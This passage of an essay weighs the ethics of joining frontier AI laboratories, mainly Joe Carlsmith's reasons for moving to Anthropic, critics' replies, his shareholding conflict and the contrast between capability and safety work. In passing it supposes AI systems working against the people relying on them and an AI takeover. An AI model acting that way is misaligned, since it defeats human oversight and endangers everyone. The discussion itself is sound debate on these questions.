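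His rules clearly favour inaction. He says he fears the consequences of acting more than those of not acting, because some failures are irreversible. Defenders of building can reply that letting a careless rival go first could be just as irreversible, and that a rule only careful people follow may leave the building to careless ones. His principles do not fully resolve this objection. But they allow a developer to race if it can produce very good evidence that racing helps, and it seems reasonable to demand that evidence from someone risking everyone's life.

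### Why Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith accepts most of what the critics say but went to work at Anthropic anyway. He is a philosopher who spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, where he wrote a widely read report on AI systems that seek power. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, published on 3 November 2025, he explains his move and puts the probability that AI destroys humanity's entire future in double digits. He thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of causing or contributing to that, and that everyone who works there should face this directly.

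He does not believe any company has an adequate plan for superintelligence. The best plan he knows is to get lucky or have AI solve the problem, and he spent much of a year working it out. Getting lucky would mean that aligning a superintelligence takes no great scientific advance. Otherwise, people would have to rely on AI systems they barely understand to make enormous progress very quickly, while those systems might be working against them. He thinks every company on track to build superintelligence is heading toward this plan or a worse one.

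He also thinks that the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence do not currently justify the risk, and that the only viable justification for trying to build it is that somebody else might do so instead. He supports agreements and enforcement to stop anyone from building it until people understand far better how to do so safely. He writes that in a wiser world, no company, including Anthropic, would be allowed to try.

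He joined mainly because he thinks it might be the best way for him to help. Anthropic hired him to work on the document that sets out how Claude should think and behave. He acknowledges the objection that anyone can write "seriously, do not take over the world" at the top of such a document, and that the hard part is building an AI that obeys. He still sees value in the work because an AI might follow badly written instructions to a terrible result, as in the story of King Midas's wish, and because the instructions also affect whether powerful people can misuse the AI. He also wanted to see AI development from the inside after years of writing about it from a distance.

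He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. A frontier company can publish evidence of danger, set an example for the industry and support regulation, and he feels worse about the world when he imagines it without Anthropic. He admits this thought experiment can mislead, because it has to account for what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

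But he does not think the choice to work there depends on this. Someone who joins a harmful organisation usually strengthens it, but their particular work may do more good than harm. He believes that people such as Hubinger are right to do safety work at Anthropic, judged both by its effects and by moral rules. He calls this a fairly strong intuition and does not try to prove it.

He also doesn't think Anthropic should shut down on its own. If every developer would stop once the others did, each might have a duty to act as it wanted them all to act. But some say they will keep building whatever happens, so Anthropic's restraint would not be part of a shared policy. He thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of AI development and turn to advocacy or public alignment research, and he wishes he were more confident that it would do so when that time comes.

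His conditions for leaving are more personal. He can write about AI without approval, except about his work at Anthropic. If the job stopped him from writing what he wanted, he would see that as a strong reason to leave. If he concludes that joining was a mistake, he hopes to admit it and leave, but he thinks he is more likely to leave because he could do better work elsewhere.

One reader called the statement a full justification for not working at Anthropic that somehow reaches the opposite conclusion. Another replied that Carlsmith weighs the arguments differently. Someone can support a treaty that bans a weapon and still think their own country should keep it until others sign, so his position is not contradictory. But the first reader also asked why he did not use his reputation to campaign for such a treaty on AI. Carlsmith answers in part that a pause helps only if the time is used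 for something, and that safety research would make it useful. He deliberately leaves out his reasoning about what else he might have done, so this objection remains open.

Readers also asked when Anthropic should drop out, which the statement does not address. One of them quoted Holden Karnofsky, who had said in an interview that he would want to stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the AI only might be dangerous, his decision would depend on whether stopping would persuade governments and rivals to act. He was speaking for himself, and could not name a test result that would settle the question. His answer is honest, but it does not meet Saunders's principle of writing down the conditions in advance.

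The most practical criticism came from a reader who asked why someone who would influence judgements about safety should own shares that lose value if he judges a model unsafe. Carlsmith called the conflict of interest real. He planned to accept the shares for the time being, because the money could go to charity and would give him and his family security, and to reconsider as his role changed. He could have removed this particular conflict by refusing them. He says much depends on Anthropic being willing to stop, so accepting the shares weakens an otherwise unusually candid statement.

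### Founding a laboratory and working at one

George's case is about an employee and fits founders poorly, because the weapons laboratory exists whether or not he joins it. To resemble Anthropic's founders, he would have to start a second weapons laboratory because he distrusted those running the first. Founders cannot easily say that somebody else would have done the same, and they are responsible for the extra competition as well as for whatever safety work they make possible. Those who still run a laboratory can also stop or ask governments for a halt, which is why Soares demands more of them than of their staff.

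Capability work, which makes models more powerful, is closer to George's job. But the older chemist wanted George because he would do the research with less zeal, whereas a laboratory that needs to lead hires capability researchers because they are better than the alternatives. A worried researcher who does the job well therefore speeds up what they fear. One who did it badly on purpose would live with the constant deceit that Glover warned about. The moral case for such a job has to rest almost entirely on the claim that the company as a whole lowers the risk.

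Carlsmith points out that safety researchers do not need that claim to be true. They do need their work to help more than it harms. Critics who advise against joining any frontier laboratory doubt that it does, because a laboratory will use whatever it can to improve its products. Training models on people's ratings of their answers, a method that came partly from alignment research, helped turn language models into chatbots that millions of people would use. Safety staff can also make a company look more responsible than it is. In the argument beneath Samin's post, the commenter who opposed building compared safety staff to officials in a murderous political party who only did the paperwork.

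Some people stay at AI laboratories so they can warn the public if something goes badly wrong. Critics answer that laboratories may show the most alarming evidence only to senior staff. They add that a whistleblower usually gets one chance and may wait too long for proof that outsiders would accept. Saunders thinks people should usually leave if information is kept from them or they see bad decisions go uncorrected.

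Given these differences, Coxon and Hubinger could both be right. If Anthropic raises the total risk, Coxon was right to give up capability work there. Hubinger could still be right to stay if his alignment research makes a takeover less likely and he would leave if it stopped doing so.
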